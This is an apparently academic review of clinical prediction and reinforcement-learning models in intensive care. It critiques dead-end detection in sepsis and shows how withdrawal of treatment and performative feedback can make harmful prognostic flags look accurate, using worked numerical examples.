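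van Geloven and colleagues recommend that developers begin by writing down exactly what the model predicts: for whom, at what moment, over what period and under which treatment. For coma after cardiac arrest, such a statement might be "the chance that an adult still in coma 72 hours after the arrest will be conscious at six months if ventilation and blood-pressure support continue for at least two more weeks". Each part affects the data. Follow-up has to start at 72 hours for everyone. Patients whose treatment stopped before then fall outside the statement, and the model has nothing to offer on whether that was right. The inputs must come from before the 72-hour mark, while the developer still needs to know when treatment stopped afterwards, and why.

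To estimate a prognosis under a stated course of treatment from past records, developers usually censor patients when their treatment departs from that course and weight the remaining patients to compensate. The weights must account for every factor that affected both the treatment decision and the outcome, updated as the patient's condition changed. Some of these factors may not belong in the model that clinicians use. For example, Taran and colleagues note that withdrawal is associated with insurance status. If insurance also affects rehabilitation, the developer should adjust for it in the weights, even if nobody would want a prognosis that depends on it.

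A randomised trial of a treatment removes much of this difficulty, because chance decides who receives it. But trials are often small and admit only selected patients, and staff may still withdraw life support later in either group. Cohorts in which withdrawal is rare also provide outcomes. Without either source, the prediction is only as reliable as the assumption that the records contain the factors that led doctors to withdraw treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to state that assumption and defend it. Someone asked to approve a flag that marks patients as unrecoverable can test the assumption by showing the list of variables to a few of the doctors who made the decisions and asking them what is missing.

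## Testing a claim that reinforcement learning has found a point of no return

To say that a patient has reached a dead-end is to claim that the patient will die whatever anyone does next. This is a broader claim than a prognosis under a stated treatment, which covers only one course of care. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) reports finding such states in the records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The method is based on a mathematical proof, so a reviewer has to work out which parts of the claim the proof supports and which depend on the data.

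### States, treatments, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning models care as a series of steps. At each step, the patient's state summarises the measurements so far. Staff choose a treatment, and the probability of each possible next state depends on the current state and that treatment. The series ends in a terminal state, here recovery or death. A reward is a number the developer attaches to a step, and a policy is a rule that gives the probability of choosing each treatment in each state.

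The value of a treatment, written Q(*s*, *a*), is the expected total reward after giving treatment *a* in state *s*. Suppose the reward is -1 for death and 0 for everything else. A dose leads half of patients to recovery and half to a worse state, where one treatment carries a 40% risk of death and another carries 90%. With the better treatment, the worse state has a value of -0.4, so the dose has a value of half that, or -0.2.

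The algorithm works backwards in this way from the last step of each record. Its answer assumes that doctors will choose the better treatment later. If they chose the worse treatment half the time, 32.5% of patients would die instead of 20%.

### How dead-end discovery works

Fatemi and colleagues set up the same problem twice. In one version the only reward is -1 for death, and in the other it is +1 for recovery. Many applications discount later rewards, but these two versions do not, so a death in three days counts as much as a death tonight. A treatment's value is called *Q*<sub>D</sub> in the first version and *Q*<sub>R</sub> in the second. Without discounting, -*Q*<sub>D</sub> is the minimum probability of death after the treatment and *Q*<sub>R</sub> is the maximum probability of recovery, both assuming the best possible choices from then on.

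The minimum probability of death has three parts:

-*Q*<sub>D</sub>(*s*, *a*) = *P*<sub>D</sub> + *F*<sub>D</sub> + *M*<sub>D</sub>

*P*<sub>D</sub> is the probability that the treatment takes the patient into a dead-end, and *F*<sub>D</sub> is the probability of death at the next step. *M*<sub>D</sub> is the probability that the patient avoids both but dies later despite the best treatment. A state is a dead-end exactly when *Q*<sub>D</sub> is -1 for every available treatment.

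This leads to a safety rule that a policy should choose each treatment with probability at most 1 + *Q*<sub>D</sub>. The aim is that if a treatment leads to a dead-end or immediate death at least 80% of the time, the policy should choose it at most 20% of the time. The rule achieves this because *M*<sub>D</sub> cannot be negative, so -*Q*<sub>D</sub> is at least *P*<sub>D</sub> + *F*<sub>D</sub> and the limit is at least as strict as it needs to be.

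The rule is useful in the states before a dead-end, where some treatments are still safer than others. Inside a dead-end the limit is zero for all treatments, so no policy can satisfy the rule. The theorem also gives no reason to stop treating a patient in a dead-end, because giving no drugs is one of the options and has the same value of -1 as the rest.

The proof concerns the true values, which nobody knows. In practice, one neural network condenses the patient's history into a state, a second estimates *Q*<sub>D</sub> and a third estimates *Q*<sub>R</sub>. The system raises a flag only if both estimates cross their thresholds. But every stay in the data ends in either recovery or death, so the true *Q*<sub>R</sub> is 1 + *Q*<sub>D</sub>. The third network is a useful check on learning errors in the second, but not on errors in the outcome labels, because both networks learn from the same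 labels.

### The sepsis experiment

Fatemi and colleagues used data on 19,611 adults with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. The data came from MIMIC-III, which preceded the MIMIC-IV database and covers the same Boston hospital. They divided each stay into four-hour steps with 44 measurements. Each of the 25 treatment choices combined one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. They kept 15% of the patients for testing, including 2,660 survivors and 282 non-survivors.

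A red flag required a *Q*<sub>D</sub> of -0.25 or lower and a *Q*<sub>R</sub> of 0.75 or lower. The paper reports that 2.7% of non-survivors had entered unavoidable dead-ends 48 hours before the end of their record, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Those rates would amount to about eight non-survivors and five survivors across the whole test set.

The appendix shows that the true numbers are smaller, because each rate covers only patients whose record reached back that far. It omits the size of each group, but one can work it out for non-survivors from the percentages. Only a group of 185 fits all ten 48-hour percentages, so 2.7% is five patients. The 24-hour percentages fit a group of 246. For survivors, one can calculate only a maximum, by assuming that all 2,660 had long enough records.

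| Time before the record ends | Non-survivors with a record that long | Non-survivors in a red-flagged state | Survivors in a red-flagged state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 185 | 5 (2.7%) | At most 6 (0.2%) |
| 24 hours | 246 | 26 (10.6%) | At most 3 (0.1%) |

The evidence for dead-ends two days ahead therefore comes from five flagged patients who died. Up to six others with the same flag survived. This is possible despite the tiny false-positive rate because survivors greatly outnumbered non-survivors. By definition, no patient survives a dead-end, so the system misclassified each of those survivors.

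The flag separated the groups much better at 24 hours, but four hours before the end, 78% of non-survivors were not in a red-flagged state.

The paper's introduction also states that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival. This figure comes from the 24-hour mark, where 30 of the 246 non-survivors had received a treatment whose own value crossed the red thresholds. Crossing them does not show that the treatment did harm, because if a patient is so ill that all 25 choices have a value of -0.6, any of them will count as dangerous. Showing harm requires a comparison with a better option. Fatemi and colleagues compared the treatments given with the five that had the best estimated values and found a clear gap, but the reliability of that finding depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

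### A threshold of -0.25 when certainty is -1

Read literally, the red threshold describes a patient with at least a 25% risk of death and up to a 75% chance of recovery, which few people would call a point of no return. The theorem guarantees that some threshold separates true dead-ends from all other states, but the proof allows that threshold to be extremely close to -1. Fatemi and colleagues chose -0.25 after comparing the distributions of the estimates for survivors and non-survivors.

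The researchers do not insist on -1 because networks of this kind tend to overestimate values, so a true dead-end may score well above -1. In a small simulated maze, where they knew the location of every dead-end, a threshold of -0.7 worked for most states after incomplete training. This is a fair argument for using the score to rank patients, but it means that -*Q*<sub>D</sub> can no longer be interpreted as a minimum probability of death, as the theorem requires.

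Two other choices move the system further from the theory. Each batch of 64 training examples included two from a pool containing only the last step before each death. This gave fatal steps more weight than they have in the hospital's records, which tends to raise the estimated risk. In theory, a state is a dead-end only if even the best treatment would fail, but the system flags a state by the median value of the 25 treatments. Fatemi and colleagues use the median because extreme estimates are the least reliable. A patient can therefore receive a red flag even when 12 of the 25 treatments have better values than the median.

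Fatemi and colleagues' own follow-up suggests that the flags often appear while recovery is still possible. They examined patients with at least 24 hours of data before their first flag and 16 hours after it, counting both red flags and a more sensitive yellow flag with thresholds of -0.15 and 0.85. Of these 151 patients, 77 survived. Survivors and non-survivors had similar scores before the flag and diverged afterwards, which Fatemi and colleagues take as evidence that the groups did not differ from the start. Similar scores are weak evidence of that, since the groups may have differed in something the records left out, such as how much treatment the patient wanted.

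### Where withdrawn treatment enters

Fatemi and colleagues record a "death" at a patient's final observation if the patient died within 48 hours of it. They state that this includes cases where staff disconnected support devices or the patient asked for treatment to stop. These cases receive the same reward of -1 as a death under full treatment. The definition also counts some deaths as recoveries, such as when a patient leaves intensive care for comfort care on a ward and dies there three days later.

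Withdrawal of ventilation is not among the 25 treatments, so the algorithm treats it as something that happens to patients in a certain state, like a cardiac arrest, rather than as a choice someone could have made differently. "Death regardless of future treatment" therefore means death at any dose of fluid and vasopressors, assuming the hospital keeps withdrawing other treatment as it did in the past.

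Decisions to limit treatment can also affect the inputs, because the network that builds the state receives the previous treatment as well as the measurements. If staff reduce vasopressors because they have changed the aim of care, the reduction becomes part of the patient's state, and the network can learn that death usually follows.

Such decisions can be hard to spot in the data. Critics of the AI Clinician, an earlier system that recommended sepsis treatment, built a similar model and described a patient whose doctors tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours and hardly increased vasopressors. The system's developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that external factors probably explained this and that the critics should perhaps have left the patient out.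 They did not name the factors, but a limit on treatment would produce this pattern. Fatemi and colleagues built their data set with a version of the AI Clinician's procedure.

They also looked at the nursing and scan reports of individual non-survivors, and wrote that the notes "confirm existence of dead-ends". Part of the confirmation was a discussion about moving a patient to comfort care. All three of their published examples include a decision or discussion of this kind:

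- One patient's values collapsed about a day into the record. A nursing note from that step describes low blood pressure after intubation, and raises the possibility of comfort care once the patient's brother arrives. Staff continued full treatment for the time being, and a do-not-resuscitate order followed on the third day.
- A patient with a severe infection of the abdominal wall received such an order after about a day. A later note records maximum support but some improvement in the acidity of the blood. Eight hours after that note the family asked for comfort care, and the patient died soon afterwards.
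- Staff obtained a do-not-resuscitate order by telephone for a patient with liver failure, and the same note reports better oxygen levels. Two days later they planned to remove the breathing tube and give comfort care only.

These patients were extremely ill, and continued treatment might well have failed. But the notes are evidence of what staff and families believed. If a model learns from deaths that followed such beliefs, the same beliefs in the notes can't independently confirm its flags.

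### Twenty patients in the same state

A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose twenty patients are in the same state and receive the same treatment, and their records end at the next step. Staff withdraw life-sustaining treatment from twelve, two die under treatment, and six recover. What is the value of the treatment?

| Assumption about the 12 | *Q*<sub>D</sub> | *Q*<sub>R</sub> | Red flag |
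|---|---|---|---|
| All would have died | -14/20 = -0.70 | 0.30 | Yes |
| They were like the other eight, so the analysis excludes them | -2/8 = -0.25 | 0.75 | Exactly at the threshold |
| All would have recovered | -2/20 = -0.10 | 0.90 | No |

If *d* of the 12 would have died anyway, *Q*<sub>D</sub> is -(2 + *d*)/20, which reaches the red threshold of -0.25 when *d* is 3. The safety rule would allow the treatment at most 30% of the time if all 12 would have died, and at most 90% if none would have. Six patients recovered, so the state is not a dead-end under any of these assumptions, but counting every withdrawal as an unavoidable death puts *Q*<sub>D</sub> at -0.7, well past the red threshold.

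The assumption also affects earlier states. If half the patients in an earlier state go on to this one and the other half recover, the earlier state has a value of -0.35 or -0.05, depending on what one assumes about the same 12 people. A value of -0.35 raises a red flag, while -0.05 raises none. A warning many hours before death may therefore result from decisions that doctors had not yet made.

### The risk-sensitive version

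Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the original method was too optimistic because it used only the average outcome. Their version learns the whole distribution of possible returns and averages the worst part of it. For example, to use the worst tenth, it draws 1,000 values from this distribution and averages the lowest 100.

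They tested it on 6,188 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-IV, of whom 836 died. On average, it raised flags about ten hours earlier than the original method. Its AUC for separating non-survivors from survivors was 0.79, compared with 0.66 for the original.

Earlier flags are valuable if staff respond by looking for a better treatment, but they are weaker evidence that no treatment will work. In the version that tracks death, the only possible returns are -1 for death and 0 for survival. For a patient with a true 10% risk of death, a perfect model would draw about 100 deaths in 1,000 samples, and the worst 100 would average -1, the same score as for a patient who is certain to die. Real networks give smoother estimates, and the researchers adjust the thresholds accordingly, but a score designed to emphasise bad outcomes is poorly suited to distinguishing patients at serious risk from those who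 cannot be saved.

The new version also includes a penalty that lowers the estimated value of treatments that rarely appear in the records. This is sensible in a system that recommends treatments, because it discourages untested choices. But a dead-end detector flags patients when these values are low, so the penalty could make a patient look closer to a dead-end partly because doctors had tried few treatments on similar patients.

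Killian and colleagues again count a patient as a non-survivor if death came within 48 hours of the last observation, and their description of the data still has no separate category for withdrawal of treatment. A model that became better at predicting when doctors would withdraw treatment would score a higher AUC on this test. Killian and colleagues make no claims about how treatments affect outcomes.

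### Newer work in intensive care

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) addresses withdrawal directly. Guidelines call for more support when a patient in septic shock gets worse, but in the records some of the sickest patients receive less, because staff have moved to comfort care. Ren and Liao call this the palliative confounder. They cite a review in which the share of intensive-care deaths that followed withdrawal ranged from 0% to 84%, and they note that their data had no labels for the goal of care.

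Ren and Liao compared two models trained on MIMIC-III. One learned to imitate doctors, and its inputs included the treatments already given. The other received only the patient's measurements, and its training gave less weight to common actions. Ren and Liao then took real patient records and replaced the readings of lactate, which rises in the blood during shock, with 15 fixed levels from low to extremely high. They left everything else unchanged and recorded how much treatment each model recommended.

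The second model's recommendations rose steadily, by about 10%. The imitating model's recommendations fell by about 15% at moderate to high lactate, then partly recovered at extreme levels. Yet the imitating model scored better on both standard tests, which measure how closely a model matches doctors' actions and how much reward its policy should earn.

This is good evidence that the standard tests can miss dangerous behaviour, but weaker evidence about the cause. Ren and Liao did not retrain without the patients whose treatment stopped, so the link to comfort care is a plausible inference. The two models also differed in several ways, and the lactate results come from a single training run of each.

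When the training data include patients whose treatment was withdrawn, a recommender may learn to reduce treatment when patients deteriorate, and a dead-end detector trained on the same data may learn that those patients always die.

Other recent systems mostly concern which treatment to choose, and the effect of a withdrawal of treatment on them depends on their rewards. *medR* (2026) covers sepsis, ventilation and kidney support. For its sepsis data, it lists exclusions for missing information and short stays but not for treatment limitation, so patients whose treatment was limited remain in the data. *DeepEN* (2025), which concerns tube feeding, makes death the dominant part of the reward and uses only the periods when feeding was running. If staff stop feeding because they have moved a patient to comfort care, the usable record ends there, and the patient's death counts against the earlier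 feeding decisions unless the developers handle such deaths separately.

*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) uses data from 47,144 stays and argues that developers must penalise death. Otherwise, a system might favour drugs that reduce pain during the stay but are associated with more deaths after discharge. The concern is reasonable, but dying patients often receive opioids and sedatives for comfort. If the data do not identify these patients, a penalty for death will make the drugs look more dangerous than they are.

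*Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the problem by leaving death out of the reward. Its system adjusts ECMO settings for children and learns from the stability of their measurements and their brain injury scores. Withdrawing life support therefore brings no penalty for death, though it can still cut short the period in which a child's brain might recover. The system was not built to find dead-ends, and data from only 78 patients would be a poor basis for finding them.

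### What the method was meant to do

Much of this criticism applies to a use that Fatemi and colleagues oppose. Their main aim was to identify treatments to avoid. Records from one hospital are rarely enough to find the best treatment, because that requires comparing long sequences of choices that doctors may never have tried. Learning that a particular choice tends to end badly takes much less data. Sepsis is a sensible condition to try this on, since treatment can contribute to a patient's decline.

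The second aim was to draw attention to deteriorating patients while they could still be helped. Fatemi and colleagues write that nobody should use the system in isolation to exclude patients from treatment, for example by refusing to admit them. They also warn against reading a red flag as a mathematical dead-end. Killian and colleagues repeat the warning about exclusion.

A loose threshold is defensible for the intended use. If a flag brings a senior doctor to the bedside, a false alarm takes some time, and the patient may benefit from the extra attention. The same false alarm could be fatal if staff took it as a reason to limit treatment. But both papers define a dead-end as a state in which death is unavoidable, which sounds like a reason to stop treatment. The wording of the alert also matters, because the warnings will not protect patients if a hospital adopts the flag and its name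 without them.

### Checks for a reviewer

The most informative check is to recode the withdrawals and retrain the model. *mimic sepsis*, by Subramanian and Killian, provides public code that rebuilds the sepsis data set from MIMIC-III, and Fatemi and colleagues have published their code and trained models. The reviewer would need to identify withdrawals, which the nursing notes often mention, and then train one version that counts them as deaths, one that censors them and one that counts them as recoveries. The third version is unrealistic, but if a patient still gets a red flag under it, the labelling of withdrawals did not cause the flag.

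Some flags will change for reasons unrelated to withdrawal. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare?* tested a closely related algorithm on patients with sepsis and found that the recommended treatments could change significantly with the input features, the length of the time step, the reward or even the random seed. A reviewer should therefore train each version several times with different seeds and check whether recoding changes more flags than a new seed does.

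A variation on Ren and Liao's test is easier to run because it needs no retraining. The reviewer can take a patient's record and lower the most recent vasopressor doses without changing the measurements. If a red flag appears, the model is probably responding to what staff did. The altered record may describe a patient who could not exist, so the result is a reason to investigate further but does not prove that withdrawal is the cause.

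Next, the reviewer should look for untried treatments, because a dead-end claim covers all 25 choices and doctors may have used only three or four of them on patients in that state. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that their networks probably extrapolate beyond the data. They also note that in a simple version of the method, where every value starts at -1, any untried treatment will look like a dead-end.

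Komorowski and colleagues restricted the AI Clinician to treatments that doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of its 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the treatment it recommended. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues group similar states together and count how often doctors made each choice in each group. Where doctors made a choice fewer than 5, 10 or 15 times, depending on the setting, the system defaults to what they usually did.

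Those counts may be enough for cautious changes to treatment, but they are far too small to show that a treatment never works. If five patients receive a treatment and all die, the true survival rate could still be as high as 45%, using a 95% confidence limit. If 15 patients receive it and all die, the rate could be as high as 18%. Ruling out a survival rate of 1% or higher would take 299 deaths among 299 treated patients. Doing that separately for 25 treatments in one state would take 7,475 deaths, and the whole sepsis data set contains 1,881. A model can use data from similar states, but the developer then has to show that the states are similar enough.

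The list of treatments also needs checking, because its 25 choices do not include surgery, dialysis or a change of antibiotic. For the patient with the infected abdominal wall, a red flag would not show whether another operation could have helped.

Finally, the flag needs testing at another hospital. Fatemi and colleagues did not do this or ask doctors to review the treatments the system advised against. The two later sepsis studies do not provide this test, because their MIMIC-IV data come from the same Boston hospital. Ren and Liao cite a 2025 study by Nauka and colleagues that documented problems when sepsis models trained in intensive care were applied in emergency care.

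The eICU database would be a good choice because its units differ widely in how often they limit treatment early. A reviewer could compare similar patients in units that often limit treatment and units that rarely do. If patients with red flags survive more often in the units that rarely limit treatment, some of the supposed dead-ends probably reflect local practice. If almost none survive even there, despite full treatment and attempts at a reasonable range of options, the claim becomes much more credible.

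## Working out whether acting on the flag will make it look accurate

Once a hospital uses a flag, the flag's apparent accuracy depends partly on how staff treat the patients it marks. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a model's discrimination will stay the same or improve after launch even though decisions based on it harm patients. They analysed a simplified hospital, which makes the mechanism easy to see but leaves out several complications.

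### How a harmful model keeps a good AUC

The hospital has one treatment, which a patient either receives or doesn't, and records one outcome, such as surviving for a year. The model uses a single yes-or-no feature, so it divides patients into two groups. Before launch, staff treated everyone or no one. After launch, they treat only the group whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold. The share of patients in each group stays the same.

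Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC after launch is at least as high as before, and harmful if either group has worse outcomes than under the earlier practice. Because the first definition depends only on the AUC, a model that changes nothing is self-fulfilling, and one that helps patients can be too.

Their main example is a hypothetical one about radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and in the example slow-growing ones don't respond at all. The hospital now treats only the patients who get no benefit. Survival falls among patients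 with fast-growing tumours, which widens the survival gap between the two groups and raises the model's AUC.

Patients with a poor prognosis may still benefit from treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues make a similar point about ECMO. A high risk of death may mean that ECMO is futile for someone with end-stage heart failure who can't have a heart transplant, but a stem-cell transplant patient might benefit despite a high risk. Some policies still use a poor prognosis as a reason to limit treatment. For example, doctors use the Manchester score in small-cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor predicted outcome.

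The general result covers any treatment that doesn't reduce survival in either group. If staff give such a treatment only to the group with the better prognosis, the AUC will be at least as high as before, provided that each group has some survivors and some deaths. The policy changes treatment for only one group, and any effect on survival widens the gap between the two. This harms patients if everyone was treated before, because the group with the worse prognosis loses the treatment, but not if no one was, because the other group gains it.

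Whether acting on the flag harms patients is a separate question. A group is worse off exactly when staff stop a treatment that was helping it or start one that hurts it. Neither result depends on how accurate the model was on the old data, so a high AUC in development or at another hospital does not show that the policy is safe.

Within this simplified hospital, one can work out whether a policy did harm from the earlier practice, the new rule and the change in AUC:

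| Before launch | After launch | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | Only patients with a good prognosis treated | Harmful | Beneficial |
| No one treated | Only patients with a good prognosis treated | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Everyone treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Beneficial | Harmful |
| No one treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Harmful | Beneficial |

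A flag that marks a patient as unrecoverable and leads staff to withdraw treatment belongs in the top row of the table. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for judging past deployments and don't recommend it for evaluating new models.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also calculated what would happen under 4,632 combinations of group size, prognosis and treatment effect. About half the combinations produced a self-fulfilling model. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even without extreme treatment effects, and also when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The researchers chose the range of settings themselves, so we can't infer from the results how common such models are in hospitals.

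### A thousand patients in intensive care

Withdrawing life support has a much larger effect than most of the treatments in that experiment. Suppose an intensive care unit has two groups of 500 patients. With treatment, 60% of group A and 20% of group B survive, and the model predicts exactly this. The hospital continues treatment only for patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 25%. This threshold is far higher than most doctors would accept, but it keeps the example simple. Staff therefore withdraw treatment from everyone in B, and 2% of them survive.

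| | Everyone treated | Treatment withdrawn from B | Same policy, model refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors in A | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Survivors in B | 100 of 500 | 10 of 500 | 10 of 500 |
| Predicted survival in B | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| Total deaths | 600 | 690 | 690 |
| Sensitivity | 400 of 600 (67%) | 490 of 690 (71%) | 490 of 690 (71%) |
| Specificity | 300 of 400 (75%) | 300 of 310 (97%) | 300 of 310 (97%) |
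| AUC | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Average squared error | 0.200 | 0.146 | 0.130 |

With only two groups, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It rises from 0.71 to 0.84 while 90 more patients die. Most of the gain comes from specificity, because those 90 patients no longer count as false positives.

The squared error is the square of the gap between the predicted chance of survival and the outcome, counted as 1 for survival and 0 for death. It also falls, even before anyone refits the model, because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict.

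Calibration does show a problem, because the model predicted that 20% of B would survive and only 2% did. But a developer who sees this gap may conclude that the model was too optimistic and apply the usual remedy, which is to refit it to recent data. The refitted model correctly predicts 2% survival. Every measure in the table is now as good as before or better, so none shows a problem, even though the hospital still withdraws treatment from B.

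Keeping the old records in the training data only slows this down. With 500 old patients and 500 new ones in B, the estimate is 11%. After another 500 new patients it is 8%, and it keeps falling towards 2%. Prince and colleagues suggest giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. If each new patient in B counted a tenth as much as an old one, the estimate after the first refit would be 18%. This is a sensible precaution, but the estimate would then depend mostly on old records and would not reflect improvements in treatment.

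### Good calibration before and after launch

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on the old data and stays calibrated after launch, it has not changed the outcome in either group. If B's predicted survival was right both before and after launch, B's actual survival must have stayed the same. Either staff treated B as before, or the change in treatment made no difference to survival. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

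That conclusion is too strong for some uses of an unrecoverable flag. If the flagged patients would have died even on the ventilator, withdrawing treatment does not change their survival, so the model stays calibrated. But withdrawal may spare them days of burdensome care that neither they nor their families wanted. The theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. A team that expects this benefit needs to measure it directly, and needs evidence from outside the model that these patients would have died anyway.

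The refitted intensive-care model also meets the theorem's condition, since its 2% prediction is correct in one period and again in the next. It has changed nothing compared with the period just before, but that period already includes the 90 extra deaths. Anyone checking calibration therefore has to ask which treatment policy produced the data that the developers call historical.

### Models that produce their own data

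*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of this problem by letting the data distribution depend on the model, whereas in ordinary machine learning the distribution is fixed. If *θ* stands for the model's settings, *D*(*θ*) is the distribution of patients and outcomes that appears once people act on the model's predictions.

The performative risk is the average error a model makes on the data it helps to produce:

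PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

Here *Z* is one patient's features and outcome, and ℓ is the error on that patient. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if its use produces data on which no other model would do better, so retraining on those data returns the same model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) says a stable model shapes the data so that "its own predictions look optimal in hindsight".

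Four possible models for the intensive care unit show how these ideas differ from benefiting patients. The threshold is still 25%, and 2% of group A would survive without treatment.

| Predicted survival in A and B | Who receives treatment | Survivors | Average squared error | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 26% | Everyone | 400 | 0.202 | No |
| 60% and 20% | A only | 310 | 0.146 | No |
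| 60% and 2% | A only | 310 | 0.130 | Yes |
| 2% and 2% | No one | 20 | 0.020 | Yes |

The refitted model, in the third row, is stable, so further retraining never uncovers the problem. The performatively optimal model predicts that almost everyone will die, so staff treat no one and the prediction is correct. The model in the top row slightly overestimates B's chances. This keeps everyone on treatment and saves the most lives, but the model has the highest error of the four.

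Low error is therefore a poor goal when predictions decide who receives treatment. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, call accuracy a paradoxical notion in such settings. They also note that ℓ can reward good outcomes instead of measuring error. If ℓ counted deaths, the model in the top row would be the best of the four. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that one can always predict social events accurately, however strongly the predictions influence them, but finds that the resulting predictions are often undesirable.

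The same thing can happen when predictions have only a mild effect. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. To apply this to patients, suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another would survive if nobody made a prediction. For each percentage point a prediction is above or below 50%, actual survival rises or falls by a fifth of a point. A model that predicts 60% and 40% therefore produces survival of 62% and 38%. Repeated retraining on the results settles at 62.5% and 37.5%, where predictions match outcomes. But the model with the lowest error predicts 66.7% and 33.3%, and actual survival is then 63.3% and 36.7%. This model exaggerates the difference between the groups, but its predictions make outcomes more predictable, and that reduces its error by more than the poorer calibration increases it.

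### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues also proved when retraining converges. The condition depends on three quantities. The sensitivity, *ε*, limits how far the data can shift when the model's settings change by a given amount. The smoothness, *β*, limits how abruptly the slope of the error can change. The strong convexity, *γ*, is the minimum curvature of the error, so a high value means that the error rises steeply as the settings move away from the best ones. If

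*ε* < *γ*/*β*

then retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most *εβ*/*γ*. When these conditions hold, the stable and optimal models are also close together if the model's influence is weak.

For a single group of patients and squared error, *γ* and *β* are both 2, so *ε* has to be below 1. Lowering the predicted chance of survival by one percentage point must therefore lower actual survival by less than one point.

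A treatment threshold violates this condition. If the prediction for group B falls from 26% to 24%, staff withdraw treatment and survival drops from 20% to 2%. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, point out that such jumps occur whenever people act on a fixed cut-off, as doctors often do. Retraining may still settle without the condition, as it did in the intensive care unit after one refit, but the theorem no longer guarantees this.

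A threshold can also create more than one stable model. Suppose the hospital uses a 10% threshold, as in the ECMO case. If the first model correctly predicts 20% survival for group B, staff keep treating the group, 20% survive, and retraining gives the same prediction. If the first model wrongly predicts 9%, staff withdraw treatment, 2% survive, and retraining never corrects the estimate to 20%. A developer could make this error by counting past withdrawals as failures to recover. After retraining, the model that started with the wrong prediction would have the lower squared error, 0.130 compared with 0.200.

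*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a more hopeful result. If part of the outcome does not depend on the model, suitably regularised retraining converges to the direction of that part, even when the model's influence is much stronger. For an unrecoverable flag, that part might reflect the severity of the brain injury. But finding the right direction would mainly help to rank patients, and doctors deciding whether to withdraw treatment also need to know whether a patient's chance of recovery is 2% or 20%.

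### Successful rescue makes a model look wrong

Acting on an unrecoverable flag tends to confirm the prediction, as in the ECMO case, while a warning that prompts a rescue tends to look wrong afterward, as in the sepsis case. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that the models whose warnings lead to the most successful treatment may look the least accurate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of 84 works on performative prediction, draws the same contrast between models that predict death and models that predict hospital readmission.

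Retraining also has different effects in the two cases. Suppose 40% of a group of sepsis patients will develop low blood pressure without early treatment, and 10% with it. Staff treat the group early if its predicted risk is above 25%. The first model predicts 40%, so staff treat everyone, and 10% develop low blood pressure. The retrained model predicts 10%, so staff stop treating the group early, and the rate returns to 40%. The next model predicts 40% again. Retraining alternates between these two predictions indefinitely, without reaching a stable model.

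In the intensive care unit, by contrast, the harmful model became stable after one refit. A team that treats stable performance as a sign of safety would be reassured by the model that led staff to withdraw useful treatment and worried by the one that led them to give it.

Farina and Perdomo show that developers can always reach a kind of stability by choosing at random between several models, however the predictions affect people. Their method needs far fewer deployments than earlier ones. But the sepsis example shows that a stable mixture can still lead to poor care. In one such mixture, half the predictions come from a model that predicts slightly more than 25% and half from one that predicts slightly less. Staff treat half the patients early, 25% of all patients develop low blood pressure, and no other prediction would have fitted the results better. Treating everyone early would have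 reduced the rate to 10%.

Whether acting on a flag makes it look more or less accurate depends on what doctors do in response, so the effect can reverse while the model stays the same. An expert comment published by the Science Media Centre describes a hypothetical tool that predicts who will recover poorly after a knee replacement. Doctors first plan to give those patients intensive rehabilitation, but places are limited and expensive, so they reserve them for the patients with the best predicted recovery instead. If the rehabilitation works, the original plan would have made the tool's warnings look too pessimistic, because the flagged patients would have recovered better than predicted. Under the new plan they miss out on rehabilitation, which helps the warnings come true.

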